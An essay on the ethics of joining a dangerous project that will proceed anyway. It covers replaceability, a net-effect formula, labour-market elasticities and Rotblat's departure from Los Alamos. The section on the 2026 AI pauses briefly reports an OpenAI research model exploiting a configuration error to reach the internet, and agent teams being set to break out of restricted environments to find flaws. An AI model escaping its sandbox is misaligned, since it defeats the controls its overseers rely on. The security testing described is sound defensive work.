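# Joining a dangerous project that will go ahead without you: when taking part does more good than refusing

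## The choice and the quantities that decide it

People are sometimes offered work on a project they think is dangerous, such as a weapon or an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable than any before it. Some accept because they believe the project will go ahead without them and that a worried person inside might at least do some good. Others think this reasoning is an excuse. Philosophers and career advisers debate the question in terms of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person declined.

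In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the problem a form that later writers still use. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work, and his poor health limits the jobs he could do well. His wife has to work to support the family, they struggle to find care for their small children, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist is not keen on it either, but he replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. He also knows that the job would then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. He is making the offer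 partly because that zeal alarms him. George's wife, to whom he is deeply attached, sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. Williams asks what George should do.

Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges an act by its effects on everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious. He objected that such a calculation leaves out integrity. The calculation is also harder than the older chemist makes it sound.

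### What one person's work changes

The older chemist is making a claim about George's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened if they had not. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, an essay from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, illustrates the idea with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had not taken the post, someone else probably would have, and many of those patients would have lived anyway. Her true impact is therefore smaller than the 100 lives she saves directly.

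The difference a worker makes depends on her colleagues as well as on her replacement. According to 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save?*, when a doctor leaves, the remaining doctors take over her most important work and drop the least important of their own, so the care lost is mostly minor. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where the next candidate would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week.

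An action can also do harm overall even when its direct result is good. In 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a bystander at an accident pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. He saved a life, but he left the victim worse off than if he had stayed at home, because the paramedics would have achieved a full recovery.

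For harmful work, the same reasoning counts in favour of taking the job. An engineer at a petrochemical company helps to put carbon dioxide into the air, but MacAskill argues that she makes nobody worse off if her replacement would have caused just as much of it, and that she may even reduce emissions if she cares about the climate and he does not. The older chemist makes the same argument about George. The argument is easy to take too far, and 80,000 Hours admits that it did so in its early days, when it sometimes used a simplified version as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. The argument shows that a person's true effect is less than their direct effect, but not how much less, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm", as the essay puts it.

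### The sum

To compare joining with refusing, a person has to set the harm of the extra work beside whatever good they could do inside, and beside what they would give up by joining. In symbols:

net effect of joining = s − (a × h) − o − f, where a = r + g

| Letter | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| s | Steering effect | The risk a participant removes from inside, beyond what their replacement would have removed |
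| r | Added share | The expected number of extra workers the project has because one person joins, usually between 0 and 1 |
| g | Quality gap | How much more the person would produce than their replacement, as a fraction of the replacement's output |
| a | Added work | The extra work the project gets because this person joins |
| h | Harm per worker | The risk added by one extra worker's output over the period considered |
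| o | Outside value | The risk the person would remove by doing their best alternative work |
| f | Refusal value | The expected risk removed because a refusal changes what other people or the project do, not counting the lost labour |

A positive result means that joining lowers the risk of catastrophe compared with declining and doing the most useful other work available, and a negative result means that joining raises that risk. The outside value and the refusal value are subtracted because a person who joins forgoes both. The formula only combines parts that writers on replaceability mostly treat separately. It counts nothing except risk, so it omits George's salary and his children's welfare, which a utilitarian would certainly count.

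Four of the letters (s, h, o and f) stand for amounts of risk, and r, g and a are plain numbers. A convenient unit for the amounts is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of catastrophe, called a risk unit here. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post, sets a precedent by calling a one-in-a-million probability of existential risk a "microdoom", and estimates that averting one is worth roughly 8,000 lives among the 8 billion people now alive. That conversion holds only if the catastrophe would kill everyone, and a smaller disaster gives a smaller figure. Every term must refer to the same disaster and the same period, because harm measured over one year can't be compared with steering measured over a whole career.

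Even a one-in-a-million chance may be worth acting on. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, notes that people routinely reduce or insure against risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, for instance in aviation, and regard this as ordinary prudence. He proposes one in a million as a very conservative threshold for "pascalian" probabilities, which are so small that acting on them for the sake of enormous stakes looks like falling for a trick.

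### Why the added work is r + g

Let one worker's output be the output of the person who would otherwise have had the job. The newcomer then produces 1 + g. But the project does not grow by a whole worker when the newcomer arrives. It grows by r on average, and so the newcomer displaces 1 − r of a worker. The extra work is what the newcomer brings less what the project loses:

a = (1 + g) − (1 − r) = r + g

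Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.4 and g is 0.1. The newcomer produces 1.1, displaces 0.6 and adds 0.5. Displacing 0.6 means that in six out of ten such cases the newcomer takes a place that someone else would have filled, and in the other four the project ends up with one more person than it would have had.

MacAskill's charity worker is the special case in which r is zero. The organisation has the same number of staff either way, so only the quality gap matters. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) makes the opposite simplification, examining how many extra jobs are created when one person enters a line of work and leaving aside the worker's quality. A person who considers only one of the two quantities can badly misjudge the effect of joining, since a brilliant engineer may add a great deal even with an r near zero, and a mediocre one may add nearly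 a whole worker to a project that cannot fill its posts.

Evidence about r comes from how the employer behaves when it fails to hire: whether it leaves the post empty, raises the pay or takes the next candidate. 80,000 Hours suggests simply asking what it would do. For g, the offer itself is some evidence. Hiring rounds do not select perfectly for performance, but the person who comes top is more likely than not to do the work better than the runner-up, as 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) observes, and if the work is harmful that counts against taking it. (A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable AI models.)

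The quality gap can also be negative. George's would be, because his rival is more zealous. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else in his place would have. When g is negative and r is close to zero, a is negative, and the project gets less work done because the person joined.

This arithmetic makes two assumptions. The first is that the displaced worker is exactly as productive as the replacement; if the person who finally drops out is weaker, the project loses less and a is larger than r + g. The second is that it doesn't matter where displaced people go. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argued that comparing oneself with a single replacement is too simple, because replacements form a chain in which the person who loses one job takes another and displaces someone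 else. George's rival will presumably look for work too, and if he finds it in another weapons laboratory, much of the benefit that the older chemist hopes for disappears. Someone who fears a whole field of research more than any one laboratory should count the field as the project.

### Evidence for the remaining letters

Harm per worker depends on how dangerous the project is and how much of that danger depends on the amount of labour. A programme held up by a shortage of materials may gain little from another chemist. Harm also depends on the kind of work. 80,000 Hours judges that, at AI companies, building larger models probably does the most to hasten powerful systems, while adapting a finished model to particular uses does less. The value of h could even be negative, for instance if an unusually responsible company kept less careful ones out of the field by moving faster.

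The useful evidence for the steering effect is what the holder of the particular role decides, what resources come with the role, and whether earlier holders changed anything. Inside a frontier AI company, a safety researcher may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than anyone outside. But s is the difference between what the person who joins would change and what whoever would otherwise have the role would change. If the company would otherwise have hired an equally good safety researcher, s is about zero, however valuable the research. Each benefit should also be counted only once. A chemist who works slowly reduces a, while one who persuades the laboratory to adopt better containment adds to s.

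A single job can add to both the benefits and the harms of joining. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, has helped developers control their models and has arguably sped up the whole field. Opponents of joining stress this point. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay against working at the leading AI laboratories, says that they have done landmark research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and that more of it would be good, all else equal, "but all else is not equal". It is right to object to looking at s alone, but evidence is needed to tell whether s is smaller than the rest.

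The outside value, o, is the easiest quantity to overlook, because thought experiments tend to remove it. Williams conceded that examples in moral philosophy arbitrarily restrict the agent's options, and that this complaint applies particularly to George, who has no other job in view. Real candidates usually have one. For those who might work on AI safety elsewhere, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives some idea of the possible scale. If adding about 9,650 people to a workforce of 350 cut the risk by ten percentage points, with everyone contributing equally, each career would avert about 10 microdooms. A model in which a tenth of the people have nine-tenths of the impact gives an average of 286. The post calls its models "extremely naive", and these two estimates differ by a factor of nearly thirty. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* adds that the next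 person to enter a field should expect to achieve less than the average person already in it. People are replaceable in good jobs too, so o has to exclude what someone else would have achieved in the same job. Otherwise the candidate takes credit for work outside the project that would have happened anyway, while taking no such credit for work inside it.

Estimating the refusal value, f, requires evidence about whether other people would learn of the refusal and whether they would still be open to persuasion. Williams doubted that George's refusal would influence others much, because George is not prominent enough to set a precedent and others in his line of work have probably already made up their minds. A famous scientist, or an employee the project could hardly do without, might judge their own refusal differently. The labour the project loses is already counted in a × h, so f excludes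 it.

### What "it will happen anyway" leaves open

Suppose the older chemist is right that nothing George does could close the laboratory. George could still affect the project's speed, form and safety. The same is true of discoveries that do good. *Can one person make a difference?* gives the example of Dr Nalin, whose cheap treatment for dehydration has saved about 50 million lives, by researchers' estimates. Someone else would no doubt have found it eventually. Yet if he brought its use forward by only five months, he saved about 500,000 people, on what the article calls a very approximate estimate. By the same reasoning, someone who brings a weapon forward by five months adds the harm it does in that time. Even if the weapon arrives on the expected day, who worked on it may affect how deadly it is and how likely it is to escape from the laboratory.

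Knowing that the project will go ahead does not determine r either. A government can be committed to building a weapon and still be short of chemists, in which case each recruit adds nearly a full worker to the project. 80,000 Hours interprets the high salaries and fast hiring at frontier AI companies as signs of such a shortage, and those companies would be very unlikely to close for lack of one applicant.

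If a perfect substitute is available, however, a is zero, the harm term drops out, and s − o − f remains. A newcomer who has no influence over the project's direction then gains nothing by joining and gives up whatever the outside work and the refusal were worth. So even at full strength, the argument only removes one reason for refusing, and a reason for joining has to come from elsewhere. It may come from s, which can be large enough to favour joining even when the newcomer also speeds the project up. It may also come from a negative a, as it does for George. Williams's description makes r zero and g negative, offers no other job, and leaves almost no one for a refusal to influence, which is why the utilitarian answer comes so quickly. If George had a decent job available in another field, or if his rival would only take his zeal to the next laboratory, the same sum could favour refusing.

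## Whether the project really will go ahead regardless

The older chemist told George that the laboratory would still exist if he refused. People who say that a project will go ahead anyway usually mean more than this, and the phrase can cover four separate claims:

- The project will exist.
- It will succeed on the same date.
- It will take the same form, with the same purpose and the same safeguards.
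- The same people will control it.

Any of these can be true while the next one is false. A government may be certain to build a nuclear reactor but finish it two years late because it can't find enough engineers. It may open the reactor on the planned day with or without a containment building, depending on who argued for the expense. And two governments may build identical reactors, but only one reactor ends up controlled by people who want plutonium for bombs.

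Someone who concludes that their choice makes no difference needs all four claims to be true. The evidence people usually offer, such as a large budget or a determined rival, mostly supports one of them, that the project will exist.

### A high probability can still move

Let p be the probability that the project goes ahead, and L the probability of catastrophe if it does. The risk is p × L. The decision whether to join depends on how much p × L differs between joining and refusing, and that difference need not be small even if p is high.

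A project might be 99% likely to go ahead if an engineer joins and 98.99% likely if she refuses, with a 2% chance of catastrophe if it goes ahead. Her choice then has a one in 10,000 chance of being pivotal, meaning that it changes whether the project happens. Refusing lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.0001 × 0.02, or two in a million. Another project could have only an even chance of going ahead, depending on a cabinet vote that she can't influence. Her refusal wouldn't change that project's chances at all, even though it is far less certain to go ahead than the first.

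She can also change L without changing p. If the project is certain to happen and her work inside it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.999%, she removes ten risk units. The sum already includes these effects. The term a × h covers a fall in p because the project lacks her labour, f covers a fall in p because her refusal persuades other people, and s covers a fall in L through her influence inside the project.

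Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people worried about AI often treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited. They act as though, if nobody can hold AI back forever, nobody can hold it back at all. She allows that this diagnosis may be unfair, but it describes a real mistake, which is to treat the claim that AI will eventually be built as if it settled when.

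### "If it's going to happen anyway"

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In the email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from public records, he added that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with some sort of nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI later that year.

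Altman took it for granted that AI would exist, but his plan made sense only if who controlled it could still change. He hoped that a nonprofit would also change the form it took. His argument ignores when AI would arrive. A second well-funded project might bring powerful AI sooner, both through its own work and by giving Google a reason to hurry. Founding one lowers the risk only if having better people in charge reduces it by more than the earlier arrival increases it. The argument is also harder to apply to someone who joins such a company as its thousandth employee, since she has little effect on which company builds powerful AI first.

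Musk also had a rival in mind. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI company Anthropic, writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

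### When everyone cites everyone else

Suppose that four companies would each prefer to stop, provided the other three stopped too. All four will continue if each expects the others to continue, but all four will stop if each expects the others to stop. An accurate prediction that the project will go ahead is therefore weak evidence that it had to. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen on a related point, that even if machines do not determine the course of events, powerful people act on the belief that they do, and this "has real consequences".

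In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's later writing, argues that by racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Anthropic leads others to race as well, but grants that its example also leads them to compete on safety.

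Grace points out that if the United States rejects limits on AI only because it fears China would rush ahead, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, because the United States would agree. The same is true with the countries swapped. Each country therefore has more power over the outcome than it thinks, as long as the other really wants to stop.

Some rivals don't want to stop, though. A company whose owners think the danger is imaginary will carry on whatever anyone else does, and then "someone else will do it" is true. Outsiders can't tell a reluctant competitor from a determined one until somebody stops, or credibly offers to, and the others have to respond.

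### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat went to work on the atomic bomb because he believed another country would build one anyway. It had occurred to him in February 1939 that splitting uranium might produce a huge explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that he tried to put the idea out of his mind because he did not think a scientist should make such weapons, but worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples.

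That summer he consulted his former supervisor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who said he would never do this kind of work himself but would not try to influence Rotblat. Germany overran Poland within weeks of the outbreak of war, and Rotblat wrote that this finally overcame his scruples. Rotblat (1985) explained in *Leaving the bomb project* that he had thought the only way to stop Hitler from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate, though he never intended anyone to use it.

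Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, early in 1944 and almost at once began to doubt his reason for being there. The Americans were making an enormous effort with an economy the war had left intact, and they were still far from a bomb, so Germany could hardly be ahead. He stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. In March General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies who were losing thousands of people a day on the Eastern Front. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their project long before. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

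The belief that brought him into the work was false for much of the time he acted on it. He could not check it, because the information he needed was a wartime secret. Even if the belief had been true, it would not have been enough. *leaving manhatten project* (2005), a blog post that reprints part of his article, includes his later judgment that deterrence would have failed against Hitler, who might well have ordered the destruction of London from his bunker regardless of retaliation.

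The American project went ahead without Rotblat, testing a bomb in July 1945, and the United States then used two against Japan. By then, his reason for joining no longer applied. Rotblat asked why colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany didn't leave when he did. The most common reason they gave was that they wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on a German bomb, so these colleagues were no longer staying for the reason they had joined.

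OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a page from the US Department of Energy's history of the project, describes him as the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying. The intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to say why he was leaving, so the official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from East and West. His biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances of his departure were "far more complicated" than the moralistic account Rotblat published forty years later, though "no less noble".

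### Whether people can hold a technology back

Rotblat was wrong about one rival in one war. Grace disputes a broader version of the premise, held by many people, that nobody can stop a valuable technology once it is possible. She argues that people hold valuable technologies back all the time, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s the biologists who first recombined DNA agreed to suspend their own experiments and later wrote rules that prohibited some of them.

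Economic pressure is also weaker than the premise assumes. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illness was killing roughly 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was restraining penicillin, so the delay is odd if useful inventions arrive more or less automatically.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, makes a similar historical argument in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He finds a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that governments and others delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many people at the time thought their development was inevitable. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, but says many still need much more analysis.

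They do need it, because people sometimes abandon a technology for reasons other than restraint. Electric cars, for example, may have lost to petrol cars early on because their batteries were poor. Even 160 genuine cases would not show how often restraint succeeds, since nobody has counted the attempts that failed, but they would refute the claim that it never does.

The argument from competition is narrower and harder to answer. Grace describes a version from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so less careful developers would build it first. Global coordination might prevent this, but some of the countries involved are large and hard to talk to. On this view the vaccine ban is a poor comparison, because a country that goes without a vaccine doesn't give a rival power over it.

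Of Grace's examples, human genetic engineering comes closest to meeting this objection. She notes that many countries have left it alone without any explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive, and that China imprisoned a man who edited babies' genes. But any national advantage would take a generation to arrive, while governments expect one from AI much sooner. Grace would answer that the comparison only works if the leading country gains something from winning. If the likely result is a system that nobody can control, refusing to build it is in each country's own interest, and good information might be enough to persuade countries to refuse. The dispute therefore depends largely on how dangerous AI is and whether governments can be convinced of the danger.

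### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held up some of its training in September 2026, and Anthropic held up some of its own from November. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, and the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). That month an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

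In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced at the end of November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow.

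A frontier AI company can therefore stop for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and the White House stand in the way. These pressures are strong, but both companies resisted them.

The forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues modelled Anthropic's six-week delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones would do more. In the model, keeping that promise throughout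 the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

A sceptical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

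The pauses had a clearer effect on how the work was done than on when, since both companies tightened security and Anthropic moved staff to safety. They provide little evidence about what a new recruit could do, because executives decided on them and neither company paused for lack of job applicants.

We also learn little from them about stopping for years, which Lifland thinks safety requires. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China proves determined to race. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He must therefore mean that stopping is infeasible for the world as a whole, since he thinks Anthropic could stop. "Undesirable" is a separate argument, which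 would matter only if stopping were possible.

Governments have given more support than the companies have to the premise that the project will go ahead regardless. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese reaction to Amodei's September proposal was also hostile. But a government that refuses to slow AI development can still press companies to change how they build it, as Trump's administration has done. On 3 December 2026, its officials met six companies that had signed an AI safety accord with it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027.

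### What should change the estimate

A person with an offer in hand can look for evidence on each claim separately.

| Claim | Raises belief in it | Lowers belief in it |
|---|---|---|
| The project will exist | Its backers kept paying after a serious accident or a change of leadership | The rival it was meant to beat has given up, or its backers have stopped such work before |
| The same date | Equipment or money sets the pace, and deadlines hold when staff leave | Posts stay empty and deadlines slip |
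| The same form | Outside rules fix the design, and earlier objections from staff changed nothing | Rivals build to different standards, or the project added safeguards when staff asked |
| The same people in control | One owner will control the result whoever builds it | Rivals with different owners are close behind |

Evidence about a rival deserves particular suspicion when it comes from people who need the rival as a reason to continue. It also goes out of date, as Rotblat found, so anyone who joins because of a rival should decide in advance what news about that rival would make them leave, and how they would hear it.

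Anthropic has said it will extend its six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. An extension while competitors gained ground would be better evidence that a company can stop than the original delay, which was announced in advance with a fixed length. A matching delay by a competitor would be the most direct evidence against the belief that the others will always carry on. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, but their proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping anything.

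## Who does the work if you decline

When someone turns down a job on a project that will go ahead anyway, the added share, r, depends on what the employer does next. Economists would estimate r from two elasticities, which measure how strongly a change in pay affects the number of workers employers want and the number of people willing to do the work.

### Working out the added share

Suppose 100 more people become willing to work in a field of 10,000. Pay has to fall a little before employers will absorb them. Assume that the elasticity of demand, e_d, is 2 and the elasticity of supply, e_s, is 3, so that when pay falls by 1%, employers want 2% more workers and 3% of the workers leave. Pay then settles 0.2% lower. At that level, employers want 0.4% more workers, which is 40 people, and 60 people who would otherwise have worked in the field go elsewhere. The 100 newcomers therefore enlarge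 the field by 40 workers, or 0.4 each.

The general formula comes from the same steps. If newcomers add 1% to the labour on offer and pay falls by x%, employers want e_d × x percent more workers. The newcomers, less the people who leave, come to 1 − (e_s × x) percent. The two must be equal, so x = 1 / (e_s + e_d), and

r = e_d × x = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn uses the same fraction to argue against treating r as zero. r is zero only if employers want a fixed number of workers whatever the pay, or if other workers leave at the slightest fall in pay. It is one if employers will hire any number of workers at the going rate. If employers and workers respond equally to changes in pay, r is a half.

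Hardly anyone has measured these elasticities for the particular job a person is considering, and the measurements that exist can differ widely. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, who set out the economics for 80,000 Hours in 2014, cites one study that put the elasticity of nurses' supply to a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that put it at 0.1. If e_d is 2, r could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.95 on those figures. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting under Kuhn's post, gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

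### How one applicant can add 0.4 of a job

One extra worker has, on average, a thousandth of the effect that 1,000 extra workers would have on a market. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepts that employers ignore changes as small as one more applicant, because adjusting pay isn't worth it. But small changes accumulate until some employer does adjust.

Suppose employers reconsider their plans only after every thousandth new applicant, and then create 400 jobs. A given applicant has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one who triggers this, so her expected effect is 0.4 of a job.

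The averaging works only while she doesn't know how many chemists have signed. If the manager tells her that the budget covers exactly twelve, eleven have signed, and an equally good candidate is ready to take the last place, she should set r at about zero and disregard the elasticities.

### Four kinds of labour market

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's main conclusion is that no single value of r fits every job. The essay gives rough ranges, which are judgments from theory, not measurements.

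| Labour market | Added share | Why | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places are capped | Near 0 | A newcomer takes a place that someone in the queue would have had | Medical school, training to be a barrister in the UK |
| Skills transfer easily | Under 0.5 | Other workers leave readily when pay slips | Banking, consultancy |
| Workers strongly prefer the field | 0.5 to 1 | Other workers stay when pay slips, so employers end up with more people | Charities |
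| The employer hires everyone good enough | Near 1 | No one loses a place to the newcomer | The charity evaluator GiveWell |

A wage floor can have the same effect as a cap. If a minimum wage keeps pay in a garment industry so high that more people want jobs than can get them, another willing worker only adds to the number waiting for work. A cap also matters less at later stages of a career. Entering medical school in the UK adds almost no doctors, because the number of places is fixed, but a doctor who has already qualified adds about half a doctor by staying in the profession. Gregory Lewis, who analysed the same market separately, estimated 0.6.

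Dangerous projects can belong in any row of the table. A government weapons laboratory with a fixed number of posts resembles medical school if it has more qualified applicants than posts. If it doesn't, the cap is irrelevant. The bomb project at Los Alamos had some features of a charity. Some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed because they were curious about the science, and they would hardly have left over a 1% pay cut. A field full of physicists fascinated by their work should therefore have a higher r than a field full of people who would just as readily work in another industry.

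### Hiring without a quota

Kuhn gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example of an employer with no fixed number of posts. He says it hires as many qualified people as it can find, which he calls threshold hiring. A person who joins takes nobody's place, so declining leaves the firm with fewer resources. Kuhn grants that hiring this way may be irrational, since a firm so short of people ought to spend more on finding them, but an applicant should still assume it if that is what the firm does.

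Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the post that somebody has to set the hiring threshold. Firms gradually raise it as more good people go into finance and opportunities become harder to find, and it drops if people leave. So although each firm appears to hire without a quota, a newcomer still displaces somebody, perhaps a weaker applicant at another firm two years later. Christiano would therefore go back to using elasticities to estimate the effect.

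They are both right, over different periods. A refusal at such a firm probably does leave a gap for the next six months, but over ten years the standard has time to adjust, and r falls towards the value implied by the whole industry's elasticities. The first six months matter a lot for a project that may be finished in two or three years.

Kuhn also argues that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out what would have happened otherwise. Christiano agrees that hiring is opaque but denies that this supports r = 1. He thinks that if we can't see how a market works, we should fall back on the ordinary economic estimate, which is usually somewhere in the middle.

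### Where the displaced workers go

In January 2013 Christiano worked through several answers to the question of what taking a job changes, each correcting the one before. The early answers go from counting everything the worker does to counting only what she would do differently from a replacement, such as how she spends her salary. But her arrival also lowers pay a little and enlarges the workforce, by amounts that depend on the elasticities. He thought that in most industries workers move so easily that the workforce would grow only slightly.

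The people she displaces then set off the chain of replacements that Todd described, which nobody can follow for more than a few steps. Christiano suggested looking at the labour market as a whole instead. The market has gained one person with her skills, and people with those skills end up wherever employers will pay most for a little more of their work. On this view, it hardly matters which job she takes.

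That conclusion would startle George, since it implies that a chemist contributes about as much to chemical weapons by working on paint as by working on the weapons themselves. Christiano corrected it by noting that people also choose jobs based on their values. A chemist who will make paint but not weapons reduces the supply of labour for weapons work, and the reduction lasts if the people he displaces from paint would also refuse weapons work. Christiano wasn't sure the later steps of his argument were right.

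A practical way to deal with the chain is to estimate how much of it stays inside the dangerous field. Suppose r is 0.2 for one weapons laboratory, so each newcomer displaces 0.8 of a chemist and the laboratory gains 0.2 of a worker. If half of those displaced fill posts at rival laboratories that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains another 0.4, for a total of 0.6. The older chemist could then truthfully tell George that he would make little difference to the laboratory's staffing, even though George would be adding more than half a worker to chemical warfare.

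Where the newcomer works now also matters. If she is already at a rival laboratory, her move adds nobody to the field, and her old employer has to find a replacement.

### Why 80,000 Hours withdrew its simple version

80,000 Hours withdrew its early treatment of replaceability in a 2015 essay. In a comment under Kuhn's post, Todd says the organisation had never claimed that a person's net direct impact in a harmful career is zero. But in the essay, 80,000 Hours concedes that it had sometimes suggested that direct impact is typically near zero.

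The essay gives three reasons why the simple version was wrong. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary. The person it would have hired may be noticeably worse at the job. And if you take the job, that person does something else instead, with effects that are hard to trace. In the terms used here, the simple version set r and g to zero and ignored the chain.

The same mistaken reasoning implies that taking a good job achieves nothing, because someone else would do the work anyway. The author worries that this put some readers off jobs at valuable organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself, and apologises for that and for the delay in correcting the mistake. The author had wanted to write a full new analysis first and never got round to it.

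### How much better than the next candidate

A job offer suggests that the newcomer would produce more than her replacement, so r alone will usually understate the work she adds. If r is 0.4 and she would produce 20% more than her replacement, the added work is 0.6, and a third of it comes from her being better at the job.

The gap between the best candidate and the next depends on who applies. With 500 strong applicants, the best two are likely to be close in ability, and the employer may well have ranked them in the wrong order. With three applicants, the gap could be very large. 80,000 Hours notes that organisations often say hiring is very hard, which suggests that their top candidate is often much better than the next.

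Salary is a poor guide to how much better you are than the person who would take the job if you declined. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers at frontier AI companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and argues that they need not be close to ten times better. A small edge in ability is worth a great deal of money when one person's work reaches a huge market and several good people can't do the work of one excellent one. Similarly, few people remember who came second to Usain Bolt in the 100 metres at the London Olympics, though Bolt won by only 0.12 seconds.

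Epoch AI imagines a laboratory with enough computing power for ten large experiments. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. The quality gap here is 0.5, which is large but far smaller than a tenfold salary suggests. Hiring more very good researchers would enlarge the staff but add few insights, because they would learn from the same two experiments. This means r can overstate what an extra researcher achieves.

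### Who the replacement is likely to be

The older chemist told George that his replacement would have fewer scruples. This should generally be true of work that scrupulous people avoid, because the people left to hire are the ones who mind it least. With fewer people willing to do the work, the pay should also rise. Adam Smith gave this explanation in 1776 for the exorbitant earnings of opera singers, whose profession was then disreputable.

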